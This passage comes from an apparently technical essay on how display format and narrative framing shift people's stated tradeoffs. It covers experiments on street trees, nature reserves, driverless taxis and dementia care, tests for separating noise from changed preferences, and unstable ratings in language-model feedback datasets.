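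The researchers report significant differences between text and virtual reality in every row except the last, but their tests seem to overstate the significance. Their estimates imply that the two groups' values differ by 2.4 to 3.8 standard errors for trees, which is still good evidence of a difference, but by only 1.4 for planters. The same calculation gives little reason to think that the headset added anything to the video. Even for many tall trees, where those two formats differ most, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Seeing the trees seems to have mattered more than being surrounded by them, which makes it less likely that immersion alone produced the jump in Farooq's experiment.

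Mokas and colleagues think readers misjudged the trees because they had to imagine them, and that a fair picture of the street brings out people's preferences more accurately. That is plausible for "high canopy", the term in the written version, which may have made some readers imagine dark pavements and blocked windows. But the pictures also added details that were not part of the policy. The researchers concede that answers might depend on how attractive the tall trees looked beside the low ones. They could have tested this by showing some participants the same street with a plainer model of the tall tree. If the €9.90 had fallen sharply, part of the original amount would have been due to the quality of the graphics.

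### A nature reserve in hectares and from the air

Pictures can also make an attribute matter less. In *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009) asked 288 students at the University of East Anglia about a stretch of the Norfolk coast divided between nature reserve, tidal mudflats and farmland. Each student answered 16 questions, choosing each time between the present mix of land and a different mix with a higher water bill.

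All the students first saw maps and photographs of the area. One group then read each option as a list of areas in hectares. A second group watched a computer-generated flight over the landscape, which the researchers called virtual reality although it followed a fixed path on an ordinary screen. A third group got both the list and the flight. The table gives the value students put on each hectare of reserve, in pounds a year.

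| Format | Hectare lost | Hectare gained |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | £0.93 | £0.22 |
| Flight | £0.49 | £0.15 |
| Numbers and flight | £0.53 | £0.14 |

At these rates, losing 50 of the reserve's 93 hectares was as bad as an extra £47 a year for students who read the numbers, but only £25 for students who watched the flight. The difference between the two groups is highly significant for losses but could easily be chance for gains. Bateman and colleagues also found, in a direct test, that the gap between losses and gains was smaller with the flight than with numbers alone (p = 0.003).

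Their explanation draws on Hsee's idea of evaluability. Few people know what 50 hectares looks like, and people who are unsure how bad a loss is may overvalue it to be safe. From the air, students could see that plenty of reserve would remain. But the flight might instead have made a serious loss hard to notice. The third group saw both the flight and the exact areas, and their values were almost the same as those of students who saw only the flight. So missing figures can't explain the lower values, although some students in the third group may have ignored the figures.

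The lower value isn't necessarily the right one, because much of what makes a reserve valuable can't be seen from the air. Bateman and colleagues remark that the students disliked mudflats, which are rich wildlife habitats, perhaps because people don't know or care about the creatures that live there. A more realistic picture of the mud would not have informed the students about those creatures.

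The display also affects whether people can see a difference between options at all. In a trial run for a Montréal experiment on neighbourhood choice, *Gaming platform vs. traditional text-only Stated-Preference survey of neighbourhood choice* (Mostofi Darbani, 2014) found that people walking through simulated streets couldn't tell different front yard depths apart. Mostofi Darbani then cut the options to two for most kinds of housing, 6 feet and 25 feet. Even so, people who read the depths preferred deeper yards, while those who walked the streets showed no overall preference, and residents of the central city preferred shallower ones. Some viewers may have disliked the look of a deep yard, and others may still not have noticed the difference.

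### Written facts beside pictured ones

Front yards were a small part of that experiment, which Patterson and colleagues published in 2017. It tested the common worry that pictures draw attention away from text beside them. Mostofi Darbani cites two earlier studies of housing choice as evidence for this effect. One found that attributes became more important to people when they saw them. In the other, people's answers about price made less sense when the remaining attributes were pictured. Both studies were small, and the second had 64 participants.

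He recruited people in coffee shops and analysed answers from 368 of them. Each person made six choices, each between two neighbourhoods. Half read about the neighbourhoods in a table, and the other half walked through them in a video-game environment on a laptop. In the game, they could see the type of housing, the space between buildings and the front yards, while travel times and house prices appeared as text over the scene.

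People did not put more weight on the pictured attributes. The weight against living among apartment buildings instead of detached houses fell from 1.40 to 1.02, and the weight on space between buildings barely changed. The weights on the written attributes stayed about the same or increased. Among people expecting to pay $300,000 or less for a home, the weight on each extra $1,000 doubled from 0.007 to 0.014.

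Mostofi Darbani emphasises how similar the two sets of results are, but the doubled weight on price has a large effect on exchange rates. Dividing the other weights by it gives the following sums for these less expensive homes, in Canadian dollars:

| What people would pay for | Read a table | Walked the streets |
|---|---|---|
| Detached houses instead of apartments | $200,000 | $73,000 |
| One more foot between buildings | $4,600 | $2,100 |
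| One minute less driving to work | $10,600 | $5,100 |
| One minute less walking to the shops | $4,700 | $4,300 |

The figures are rough because the published weights on price have only one or two significant digits, and he did not test whether those weights differed between the groups. But a planner who used the table to estimate how much buyers would pay for a shorter commute would get twice the amount estimated from the simulated streets, although the weight on driving time was almost the same in both.

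He suggests that readers may have pictured shabbier apartments than the modern ones in the simulation, so seeing the buildings made them less objectionable. He also suggests that laying the text over the scene and repeating it on a summary page may have kept people's attention on the written facts. People spent about 20 minutes on the simulated version and 10 on the table, so they may also have read the prices more carefully in the simulation.

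His method could also have hidden the effect he was looking for. Of the 489 people who completed the survey, he excluded those who answered inconsistently and those who always chose the best option on a single attribute. If the pictures had led some people to choose by house type alone, he would have removed them.

In *How Do Visual Representations Influence Survey Responses?*, Shr, Ready and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between neighbourhoods that differed in the green space used to manage stormwater. Four of the five attributes were visual, such as the variety of plants, according to Ready and Shr (2017) in *Citizen Preferences over Non-Hydrological Attributes of Green Infrastructure*. Some participants saw images, some read text and some had both. Those with both gave more weight to the visually prominent attributes than either of the other groups, and were less likely to ignore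 an attribute altogether.

A caption may draw people's attention to part of an image. Someone comparing two pictures of a rain garden might not notice that one has more species until the text mentions it. The Montréal simulation had no such captions for house types and yards, which could be why they gained nothing. A designer showing clips of robots could add a line such as "this robot passes closer to people". Together, the clip and the line would probably increase the weight people put on closeness more than either would alone.

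### Attributes that people can experience

*A stated choice experiment to estimate preference for fully automated taxis* (Yin and Cherchi, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of virtual reality. In the experiment, 156 people in the north-east of England chose between ordinary and driverless taxis. They answered online first, then answered the same kind of questions about a week later at a virtual taxi rank in the centre of Newcastle, where they could see taxis collecting passengers and chose a ride from a ticket board. Both versions showed fares, times and customer ratings, so the headset changed the setting much more than the stated facts.

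| What people would pay for | Online | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| One hour less waiting | £14.60 | £18.00 |
| Good customer reviews | £0.72 | £1.20 |
| One hour less travelling | £9.30 | £12.10 |

The last row is calculated from the published weights. Yin and Cherchi say that virtual reality changed the weights on waiting and reviews but not the weight on travel time, because participants at the virtual rank could see a queue and stand where they would have to wait, but never took the ride. The evidence for this difference is weaker than their explanation suggests. The value of travel time rose by 30%, compared with 23% for waiting, and the change in the weight on travel time only just fell short of significance. As with Jeong's bar charts, finding that one effect is significant and another is not is poor evidence that the two differ.

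Everyone had also answered online first, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected the results. Their later article, *Preferences for automated taxis* (Yin and Cherchi, 2024), used a control group to test for the effect of order and reached a similar conclusion. Virtual reality did not change the weights on travel time and cost, but it did change the weight on waiting, which people could experience to some extent. It also changed how people responded to social information, such as reviews and the number of other customers, and revealed larger differences between individuals in those responses.

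In the taxi experiment, people who said they trusted automation were much more likely to choose the driverless taxi when asked online. Trust made much less difference at the virtual rank, where participants could watch driverless taxis at work. The crossing results may have a similar explanation. Farooq's students who read the description may have relied on their general opinion of autonomous vehicles, while those who had just crossed in front of one may have relied on what it did. If so, the 70% is a better-informed answer about the simulated vehicles, but not about real ones.

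### Which attributes gain from being pictured

Researchers don't agree on a general rule for how display format affects answers. In *Does presentation matter?*, Netusil and colleagues tested images in a survey about green roofs in Portland, Oregon, and described earlier results on complex graphics as mixed. Mokas and Bateman found that pictures made answers less noisy, but *How Do Visual Representations Influence Survey Responses?* reports that they made answers noisier.

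Some of the disagreement disappears if pictures mainly replace what people had imagined. Tall trees would gain value and apartments would become less objectionable because they looked better in the pictures than people had imagined, and the loss of reserve land would seem less serious because people had imagined a worse loss. All three were hard to imagine, and whether a picture raised or lowered the weight people gave them would depend on what they had imagined beforehand. This explanation fits the results but is untested, because none of these researchers asked participants what they had in mind before showing them anything.

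Display format should have less effect on the weights of attributes that people already understand from a number, and the weights on travel time were fairly steady in both Montréal and Newcastle. The weight on price, however, doubled in Montréal and stayed about the same in Newcastle, although both experiments showed price in writing throughout. A change in this weight matters more than a change in any other, because willingness to pay for an attribute is its weight divided by the weight on price.

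For the delivery robots, deliveries per hour is the attribute most like travel time, and near misses are most like a tall tree. An owner who had imagined people leaping out of the way might accept more near misses after watching a robot stop a metre short of someone, while an owner who had imagined a gentler stop might accept fewer. These changes could cancel out in the average exchange rate, so a designer would learn more by asking each owner to describe a near miss before playing the video.

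## Narrative descriptions of treatments and states of health

Medical researchers often ask people to judge illnesses they have never had, so they have studied how much the description affects the judgment. One standard method, the time trade-off, directly measures how much length of life people would exchange for better health. A person reads about a state of health and says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers seven would give up three years of life to be well, so the state gets a value of 0.7.

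Health services use these values to decide which treatments to pay for. Matza, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Vignette-Based Utilities*, mention a study in which a new way to monitor glucose in diabetes improved the value by 0.03. That equals about three and a half months of healthy life over ten years, so even a small effect of wording could change a decision.

### The same illness as a list and as prose

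Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1984), in *Describing health states*, compared point-form descriptions with narrative ones. Schünemann, Ståhl and colleagues (2004), in *A Comparison of Narrative and Table Formats for Presenting Hypothetical Health States*, reported two randomised studies of patients with digestive or lung disease. The format made no difference to how patients rated three described states or their own health, although about three quarters preferred the table. This null result can't exclude a small effect, but it suggests that turning a list into sentences does little by itself.

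Matza and colleagues recommend short lists. Their example card about migraine has bullet points under headings such as "Treatment" and "Symptoms". It tells the reader that they have headaches on five to eight days a month, each lasting two to six hours, and feel worn out afterwards. With longer descriptions, people are more likely to skip or forget details. *Health state descriptions to elicit stroke values* adds that people may focus on a few key phrases and ignore the rest.

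A list can still be slanted. For example, people give stroke a lower value when its description explicitly mentions its negative effects. Matza and colleagues also advise writers to describe the typical patient and leave out unusual experiences. Following this advice for robots would hide rare failures, as showing typical clips does.

They offer a better way to handle a particular harm, which is to write two cards that are identical except that one includes the harm. The difference between the cards' values can then be attributed to that harm. A designer could describe the same robot with one near miss an hour and with two, then ask people for the exchange rate directly, as in the solar farm experiment.

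### Two truthful accounts of the same robots

A narrative usually does more than join the items of a list together. Suppose that everything in the following accounts of robots A and B really happened. The first follows a customer:

> A man with a fever ordered medicine at ten o'clock. Robot A was on duty, and it reached his door before half past. On the way it passed close to a cyclist, who wobbled and rode on. Robot A makes twelve deliveries an hour and has two near misses. When the man ordered again the next week, robot B was on duty, and his medicine was still on the shelf at eleven. Robot B makes nine deliveries an hour and has one near miss.

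The second follows a pedestrian:

> A girl was walking to school with her father when robot A came round a corner and stopped with its wheel against her shoe. She now crosses the road when she sees it. A has two near misses an hour because it takes corners at full speed. B slows down for corners and has one, but this means it makes nine deliveries an hour instead of twelve, and a few parcels arrive after lunch.

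Both accounts contain all four figures from the table, but the first would probably lead more readers to choose A, and the second more readers to choose B.

Bekker, Winterbottom and colleagues (2013), in *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, explain that stories add a point of view and a causal order to facts. The first account presents the near miss as just something that happened on the way to the customer's door, while the second presents near misses as the result of A's driving, which makes them look like a fault. Concrete details also make some consequences easier to imagine than others. For example, a wheel against a child's shoe is easier to picture than "two near misses an hour".

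A story also leaves things out. The pedestrian doesn't mention that a late parcel might contain medicine, and the customer doesn't mention that the next person in A's way might be a child. Checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't reveal these omissions. Bekker and colleagues warn that narrators may mention only the facts that mattered to their own choice, and that this smaller set is easier to take in than the full one.

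Readers of the second account learn something useful, because the table didn't show how A takes corners. An owner who switches to B for that reason is better informed. An owner who switches because of the girl's fear is harder to classify, since the table already counted the near miss but didn't include how people feel afterwards.

### Dementia described and shown

The best-known experiment on this question added a video to a spoken description. In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009) recruited 200 people aged 65 or over from clinics in the Boston area. An interviewer read everyone a description of advanced dementia as an incurable illness in which people can't communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. A randomly chosen group of 94 then watched a two-minute video with the same narration.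 It showed a woman with advanced dementia who did not respond to attempts at conversation, was pushed in a wheelchair and was fed puréed food.

Participants then said what care they would want if they developed the condition. Life-prolonging care included resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care included hospital admission and antibiotics but not resuscitation. Comfort care aimed only to relieve symptoms.

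| Preferred care | Description only | Description and video |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 64% | 86% |
| Limited | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |

The 22-point difference in support for comfort care had a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 34 points. The two groups differed somewhat in how many people had a diagnosis of dementia or had known someone with it. After adjusting for the factors that predicted people's choices, the researchers estimated that the video multiplied the odds of choosing comfort care by 3.9.

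Choosing comfort care means giving up a chance of living longer, so the video seems to have changed how people made that tradeoff. Because the video was about the illness, it may have done this mainly by changing what people thought the extra time would be like. A person could value a good year as much as before and still decide that a year with advanced dementia was worth less than they had thought.

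The video could also have made people's answers less noisy. Most people chose comfort care even without it, and some of the others may have misunderstood the illness or the options. In the choice model for the robots, a user who picks B 64% of the time would pick it 86% of the time if m, the consistency factor, roughly tripled and k stayed the same. A change in k could produce the same shares, so it's impossible to tell from the shares alone which one changed.

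A later trial is harder to explain in this way. El-Jawahri and colleagues (2016) studied 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure, according to a summary in *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*. Half heard a description of the possible goals of care, and the others also received a six-minute video and a checklist. The share who wanted life-prolonging care was 41% without the video and 22% with it, while the share who would forgo cardiopulmonary resuscitation was 35% without it and 68% with it. Reducing noise should strengthen the majority view, but here the majority view on resuscitation reversed. The checklist may have contributed to these differences, however.

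### Whether the video informed people or swayed them

One objection to vivid accounts is that they influence choices through emotion. Watching a woman who can't respond to the people talking to her is distressing, and viewers may choose comfort care in reaction to her in particular. Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that a video can be slanted towards a particular view, and theirs showed only one patient.

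Their defence is that many people can't realistically imagine an illness from words alone. Someone who hears "unable to communicate" and pictures a forgetful but talkative grandparent is choosing care for a different condition. On this view, the plain description also biases the answer, because it lets people imagine a milder illness.

The researchers tested knowledge with five true-or-false questions, such as whether people with advanced dementia can feed themselves. Before the description, both groups averaged a little over two correct answers, no better than guessing. Afterwards, the average was 3.8 for people who had only heard the description and 4.5 for those who had also seen the video. Since both groups had heard most of the answers, the video seems to have helped people take them in, which supports the defence.

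The five knowledge questions were all about how severe the illness is, so someone could answer them correctly without understanding what comfort care rules out. The researchers also did not use knowledge scores to predict choices. If people with the same scores had still chosen differently depending on their group, better knowledge of these facts would not fully explain the difference.

Follow-up provides another test, because a brief emotional reaction should fade. When the researchers telephoned six weeks later, 29% of the people who had only heard the description gave a different answer, compared with 6% of those who had seen the video. Part of this gap is to be expected, since random switching produces fewer changes when nearly everyone chooses the same option. The researchers therefore also reported a statistic called kappa, which allows for this:

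κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when everyone repeats their earlier answer and 0 when answers match no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.79 with the video and 0.35 without it, so the video group's answers were considerably more stable even after correcting for chance.

In the group without the video, 71% repeated their answer and kappa was 0.35, which together imply a chance agreement of about 56%. If the shares in the table had stayed the same, chance agreement would have been only 47%. The most likely explanation is that more people chose comfort care the second time, perhaps about 80% of the group, although the figures could also come out this way if most of the 12 people the researchers couldn't reach had wanted more treatment. If the group did move towards comfort care, people who had never seen the video came to agree with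 those who had, and emotion from the video couldn't explain that change.

The follow-up is weaker evidence than it might seem, though, because the lead researcher, who had filmed and edited the video, made all the calls and knew which group each person was in. People may also have remembered their first answer. And stable answers don't show that the video gave an accurate impression, since a video of an unusually distressed or contented patient might have led to equally stable answers.

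Researchers have also tested videos with families facing real decisions. *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia* describes a trial by Hanson and colleagues (2017) with 302 nursing-home residents and their relatives. An 18-minute video and a structured meeting with staff improved ratings of communication. They didn't change whether relatives and clinicians agreed on the goals of care after three months, but by nine months or the resident's death, 88% of relatives who had received them reported agreement, compared with 71% of those who hadn't. Agreement with clinicians doesn't measure how relatives trade one goal against another, so the trial doesn't show whether the video changed those tradeoffs.

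### When the storyteller has already chosen

The objection is stronger for stories in which a patient describes making a choice. Bekker and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of decision aids (materials that help patients choose between medical options) with and without personal stories. In every study, the stories changed people's judgements or decisions. When the two versions contained similar information, people scored equally well on knowledge tests, so learning more of the tested facts doesn't seem to explain the change. People may have learned something the tests didn't cover, such as what a treatment feels like.

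Readers of written aids were also more likely to choose what the narrator had chosen. Adding pictograms of the statistics helped to counter this influence in Fagerlin and colleagues' study of angina treatments, but adding a summary table did not in Winterbottom and colleagues' study of two kinds of dialysis. A preference learner would have trouble with such answers, since they partly reflect the narrator's exchange rate. The same could happen if the customer's account ended with the man asking the shop to keep robot A.

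Stories don't always have this effect. *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* describes an experiment in which 200 women considered surgery for a hypothetical early breast cancer. Half watched an hour-long video that included stories from 12 survivors, and half watched the same video without them. The stories affected the women's reasons for their decisions and how trustworthy and emotional they found the video. But *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* (Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues, 2021), an update of the earlier review, lists this experiment among those where stories didn't affect the choice of treatment.

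Having 12 storytellers may have helped, because no single person's choice stood out. Shaffer and colleagues describe an experiment by Witteman and colleagues that fits this explanation. One-sided comments about home birth influenced people's attitudes, especially when they included personal stories, but a set of comments with several perspectives did not. A designer could try this with the robots by giving every owner both the customer's account and the pedestrian's. The order might still matter, so half the owners should read the pedestrian's account first.

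The effect of a story also depends on its content. Shaffer and colleagues distinguish stories about how someone made a decision, what an illness or treatment was like, and how things turned out. In a decision aid for early breast cancer, stories about making the decision led people to spend longer looking for information, and stories about the experience made them feel more confident and better informed. Greater confidence doesn't show that people chose better, but the distinction is still useful for describing robots. An account of what it is like to be nearly hit can help an owner understand an outcome. A report that another owner was delighted with robot A mostly gives that owner's verdict, which a reader may adopt without sharing the same priorities.

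*Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, a review with meta-analyses, finds that patient narratives reduced the quality of decision making. Shaffer and colleagues are less negative, concluding that the evidence does not support making stories a required part of decision aids. They report that people who used aids with stories felt more conflicted about their decision and did not gain more knowledge. The result on knowledge came from comparing 7 studies of aids with stories to 11 studies of aids without them, so other differences between the aids could have affected it. Feeling conflicted isn't necessarily a bad sign, because someone who reads both robot accounts may find the choice harder now that they understand what they would give up with each option.

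### Summaries written by language models

A person would take a long time to write two fair accounts of each of hundreds of candidate policies, but a language model could do it quickly. *From Actions to Words* (2025) is about "abstractive" text summaries of reinforcement-learning policies, meaning summaries that describe the behaviour in new words instead of selecting clips of it.

A system that writes such summaries still has to choose a point of view and decide what to leave out. It may also invent a cause. For example, it might write "A has two near misses an hour because it takes corners at full speed" when the number is right but most of the near misses happen on straight pavements. A designer can check the number against recordings, but to check the cause they would need to see where the near misses happened or make A slow down at corners and count again.

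Consistent slant could be a bigger problem for a preference learner than occasional mistakes. Different human writers might favour different robots, so some of their influence would cancel out. If one model always starts with the most dramatic failure, it may push every reader the same way. Suppose users have an average k of 2.7, and this ordering raises each user's k by 0.5 while they read. The learner would estimate an average of 3.2, and robot B would replace robot A as the recommended policy for the average user. Collecting answers from more users would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

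Tests of accuracy and understanding could miss this slant. Every sentence in the customer's and the pedestrian's accounts would be accurate, and readers of either could correctly recall every score. The experiment with written comparisons of delivery routes wouldn't have detected the slant either, because it assigned participants their priorities.

A test for slant would need to leave the tradeoff to the reader. The designer could have the model write several accounts of the same two robots, with the same figures but different viewpoints, and randomly assign each user to read one account or see only the table. Every user would say how many deliveries an hour they would give up to avoid one near miss. If the answers varied with the viewpoint, the designer would know how far the writing could move k. Another group could read the table with the accounts' extra facts listed underneath, to check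 whether those facts were responsible.

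## Telling a changed tradeoff from a noisier answer

If owners say how many deliveries they would give up to avoid one near miss, a designer can compare the answers from two formats directly. Most experiments collect choices instead, which are harder to interpret because a format can change people's exchange rates or make their answers more or less consistent. Collecting more answers helps with noise but doesn't correct a changed exchange rate, so a learner has to distinguish the two.

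### One person, several pairs

In the choice model for robots A and B, the probability of choosing A depends on m(3 − k), where m is the user's consistency and k is their exchange rate. More noise means a smaller m, which brings the product closer to zero but can't change its sign. A user with k = 2 chooses A 73% of the time when m is 1 and 55% of the time when m is 0.2, and more noise alone can't bring that below 50%. If the same user chooses A only 27% of the time after watching clips, k must have risen above 3.

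A fall from 73% to 55% is ambiguous, because a rise in k from 2 to 2.8 would also produce it. Asking about other pairs can settle the matter. Suppose each pair contains a riskier robot, which has one more near miss an hour and makes some extra deliveries. The model predicts that the user will pick the riskier robot this often:

| Extra deliveries per hour | Original answers (k = 2, m = 1) | More noise (k = 2, m = 0.2) | Higher exchange rate (k = 2.8, m = 1) |
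|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 73% | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 77% |
| 5 | 95% | 65% | 90% |

More noise flattens the percentages, but the user is still evenly split at two extra deliveries. A higher exchange rate lowers every percentage and moves the even split to 2.8 extra deliveries. The designer can therefore read k from where the even split falls, and m from how steeply the percentages rise around it.

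This assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions. A tired user who always clicks the robot on the left could cross 50% with no change in k, so the designer should put the robots on random sides.

Estimating these percentages for one person would take dozens of answers to each pair, and people remember what they said last time, so researchers usually pool answers from many people. But noise can push a group's share across 50%.

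### How a group can reverse when nobody's exchange rate moves

Suppose 60% of owners have an exchange rate of 2.8, so A is worth 0.2 deliveries more to them than B. The other 40% have an exchange rate of 8, so B is worth 5 deliveries more. If every owner answers with the same consistency m, the shares choosing A are:

| m | Owners who slightly favour A | Owners who strongly favour B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
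| 10 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| 1 | 55% | 1% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 38% | 45% |

When m falls from 10 to 1, the majority switches from A to B. The added noise makes owners who slightly prefer A choose almost at random, but it barely affects the choices of owners who strongly prefer B. A learner that fitted a single exchange rate and assumed m = 1 throughout would estimate k at 2.9 from the first row and 3.7 from the second. It would then recommend a different robot, even though no owner had changed their mind about what a near miss is worth.

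If someone picks an option more than half the time, more noise can lower that to half at worst. If they pick it less than half the time, more noise makes them pick it more often. So extra noise can't cut anyone's probability of choosing an option, or the share of the group that chooses it, by more than half.

Two reversals in earlier experiments, in heart-failure patients' views on resuscitation and in students' choice of phone plan, are close to this limit. Among students who preferred one of the plans, 75% chose the reliable one in one set of units and 37% in the other. For noise to explain this, nearly everyone who favoured the reliable plan would have to always choose it in one format and choose at random in the other, while everyone else always chose the cheap plan in both. This is implausible, so a changed exchange rate remains the better explanation. A smaller reversal, such as the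 one from 53% to 33%, would be much weaker evidence of a changed rate.

Differences in taste can also look like difficulty comparing options. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that a 60% share for one option could mean that everyone picks it 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always pick it and the rest never do. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, but only 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. If everyone had the same tastes and noise were equal for every pair, the last figure would be above 84%. Differences in taste could explain the lower figure, but a researcher might conclude from it that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit.

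The same figures could come from people who never waver:

| Order of preference | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Differences in taste alone cannot explain some patterns of choice. If 90% of choices favour X over Y, 90% favour Y over Z and only 60% favour X over Z, no mixture of tastes fits, and some comparisons must be harder than others. But Si found that differences in taste explained the data well both for snacks and for an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. A learner should therefore record who gave each answer and estimate how much k varies between people, or it may treat disagreement as noise.

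### Comparing weights after allowing for noise

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard test for separating noise from changed weights in 1993. It relies on the fact that a fitted weight combines what a person cares about with how consistently they answer. For the robots, the fitted weight on deliveries is m and the fitted weight on near misses is −mk. Suppose the table gives the weights in the first row below, and the clips give one of the other two pairs:

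| Source of the answers | Deliveries | Near misses | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2 |
| Clips, with more noise | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2 |
| Clips, with a changed exchange rate | 1.0 | −4.0 | 4 |

More noise shrinks both weights by the same factor, whereas a changed exchange rate alters their proportions.

The researcher first fits separate weights for each format and records each model's fit as a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answers). They then pool the answers and fit one set of weights, but multiply all the weights for the clips by a factor λ, choosing the value of λ that fits best. In the second row of the table, λ would be 0.5 and the pooled model would fit as well as the separate ones. In the third row, no single value of λ would make the pooled model fit that well.

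The test statistic measures how much fit is lost by pooling:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood for table + log-likelihood for clips − log-likelihood for pooled answers)

With n weights per format, the separate models have 2n parameters and the pooled model has n + 1. The researcher therefore compares LR with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which shows how large LR would typically be by chance. If LR is too large to attribute to chance, the formats differ in more than noise. If it isn't, the researcher can refit the pooled model with λ fixed at 1 to test whether the noise differs. Swait and Louviere skip this step when the weights differ, because λ then has no clear meaning. The test needs at least two weights, since a single weight can always be rescaled to match.

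*Taste or Scale?* (2026) applies the test to simulated patients and caregivers choosing cancer treatments, with the same weights in both groups but different amounts of noise. The test correctly found no significant difference in weights (LR = 7.9, p > 0.1) and a clear difference in noise (LR = 134, p < 0.001). This was only one simulation, and a direct comparison of what the groups would pay for an extra month of life nearly gave a false positive (p = 0.054).

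Mokas and colleagues used the test on their street-planting experiment and rejected equal weights for every pair of formats. Their LR was 63 for text against video, 72 for text against virtual reality and 36 for video against virtual reality. But each of their separate models had 44 parameters, judging from the published fit statistics, because it also estimated how tastes varied between people. The test therefore has about 43 degrees of freedom, and LR would average about 43 even if the formats differed only in noise. On this calculation, the p-values are about 0.025, 0.004 and 0.8, so there is still evidence that text changed the weights, but none that video and virtual reality produced different weights.

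Their evidence on noise is weaker too. They estimated λ, relative to text, at 1.01 for video and 1.32 for virtual reality, and took both as significant evidence of less noise. But they tested λ against 0, and equal noise would mean a λ of 1. The virtual reality estimate is only about 1.3 standard errors above 1, and it comes from a model that assumes equal weights, which their own results contradict.

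A designer can also compare the exchange rates themselves. An exchange rate is a ratio of weights, so any factor that multiplies all the weights cancels out (Hess, 2026, *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*).

The ratio still becomes less precise when answers are noisy. If the errors in the two weights are independent, then approximately

(standard error of k / k)² = (standard error of delivery weight / delivery weight)² + (standard error of near-miss weight / near-miss weight)²

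Suppose the standard errors are 0.1 for the delivery weight and 0.2 for the near-miss weight in both formats. With the table's weights of 1.0 and −2.0, k is 2 with a standard error of 0.28. With the noisier clips' weights of 0.5 and −1.0, k is still 2, but with a standard error of 0.57. The difference between the two values of k has a standard error of 0.63, so even if clips raised k from 2 to 3, the change would probably go undetected. Finding no difference with a noisy format is therefore weak evidence that the exchange rate stayed the same.

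### Designing a format experiment

A sound experiment would measure noise within each format as well as differences between formats. One way is to assign owners at random to four groups and ask about the same pairs of robots twice, a week or two apart:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | Table | Table |
| Clips only | Clips | Clips |
| Table first | Table | Clips |
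| Clips first | Clips | Table |

The table-only and clips-only groups show how often people change their answers when the format stays the same. If 20% of their answers change, compared with 35% in the groups that switch format, the format is probably responsible for the difference. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 135 people per group if each answered one repeated pair. Reversing the order for one group helps separate the effect of format from the effect of order, which the Montréal crossing experiment could not do because everyone used virtual reality last.

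The direction of the changes alone can't distinguish a changed tradeoff from a noisier answer. Suppose an owner picks A 90% of the time from the table and 60% of the time from noisier clips, with the same k. When switching from the table to the clips, they would change from A to B 36% of the time and from B to A only 6% of the time, which looks like a shift towards B. The clips-only group would reveal the noise, because an owner like this would change 48% of their answers between two sessions of clips.

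The pairs should cover a range of break-even points, from one extra delivery per near miss to five or more, so that the researcher can estimate k and m separately for each format. Owners also need the same facts in each format, as Bateman and colleagues tried to ensure with their table and simulated flight. One more group should see the table with the clips' extra facts written underneath, to test whether missing information explains any difference between the formats.

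A group that sees both formats together is also useful, since users may eventually get both. *The effects of presentation formats in choice experiments*, a survey of 894 heads of household in South Africa about water-saving technologies, had groups for text, pictures and both. Giving the choices real consequences is harder. Fang, Nayga and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to see yogurts as text, as pictures or in virtual reality, and made some of the choices real and others hypothetical. The robot experiment could similarly promise some owners a week with the robot they pick. If clips changed only the hypothetical choices, the designer would have less reason to worry about using clips.

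### Unstable answers in language-model feedback

Few datasets of human feedback include the repeated questions that this design needs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two that let them compare a rater's answers to identical or similar items. They studied repetition and wording rather than display format, so their results show how unstable ratings can be but not how much a chart or a video would change them.

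In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged from the content of the exchanges, without asking the raters, that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences people had constructed on the spot. PRISM's ratings come from longer conversations, so the same reply may also have been more welcome in one conversation than in another.

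In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording:

| Subject of the request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
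| Security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The last two rows have similar numbers of large changes, but the changes for security research nearly cancelled out, as they would if the ratings were just noisy. The average for the reactor fell by 15 points, so the second wording seems to have lowered people's ratings. Part of that drop could still be noise, since someone confused by the second wording might choose a rating closer to the middle of the scale.

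Their most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The filter did not use repeated or reworded requests, though. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the same rater's scores in random groups of prompts

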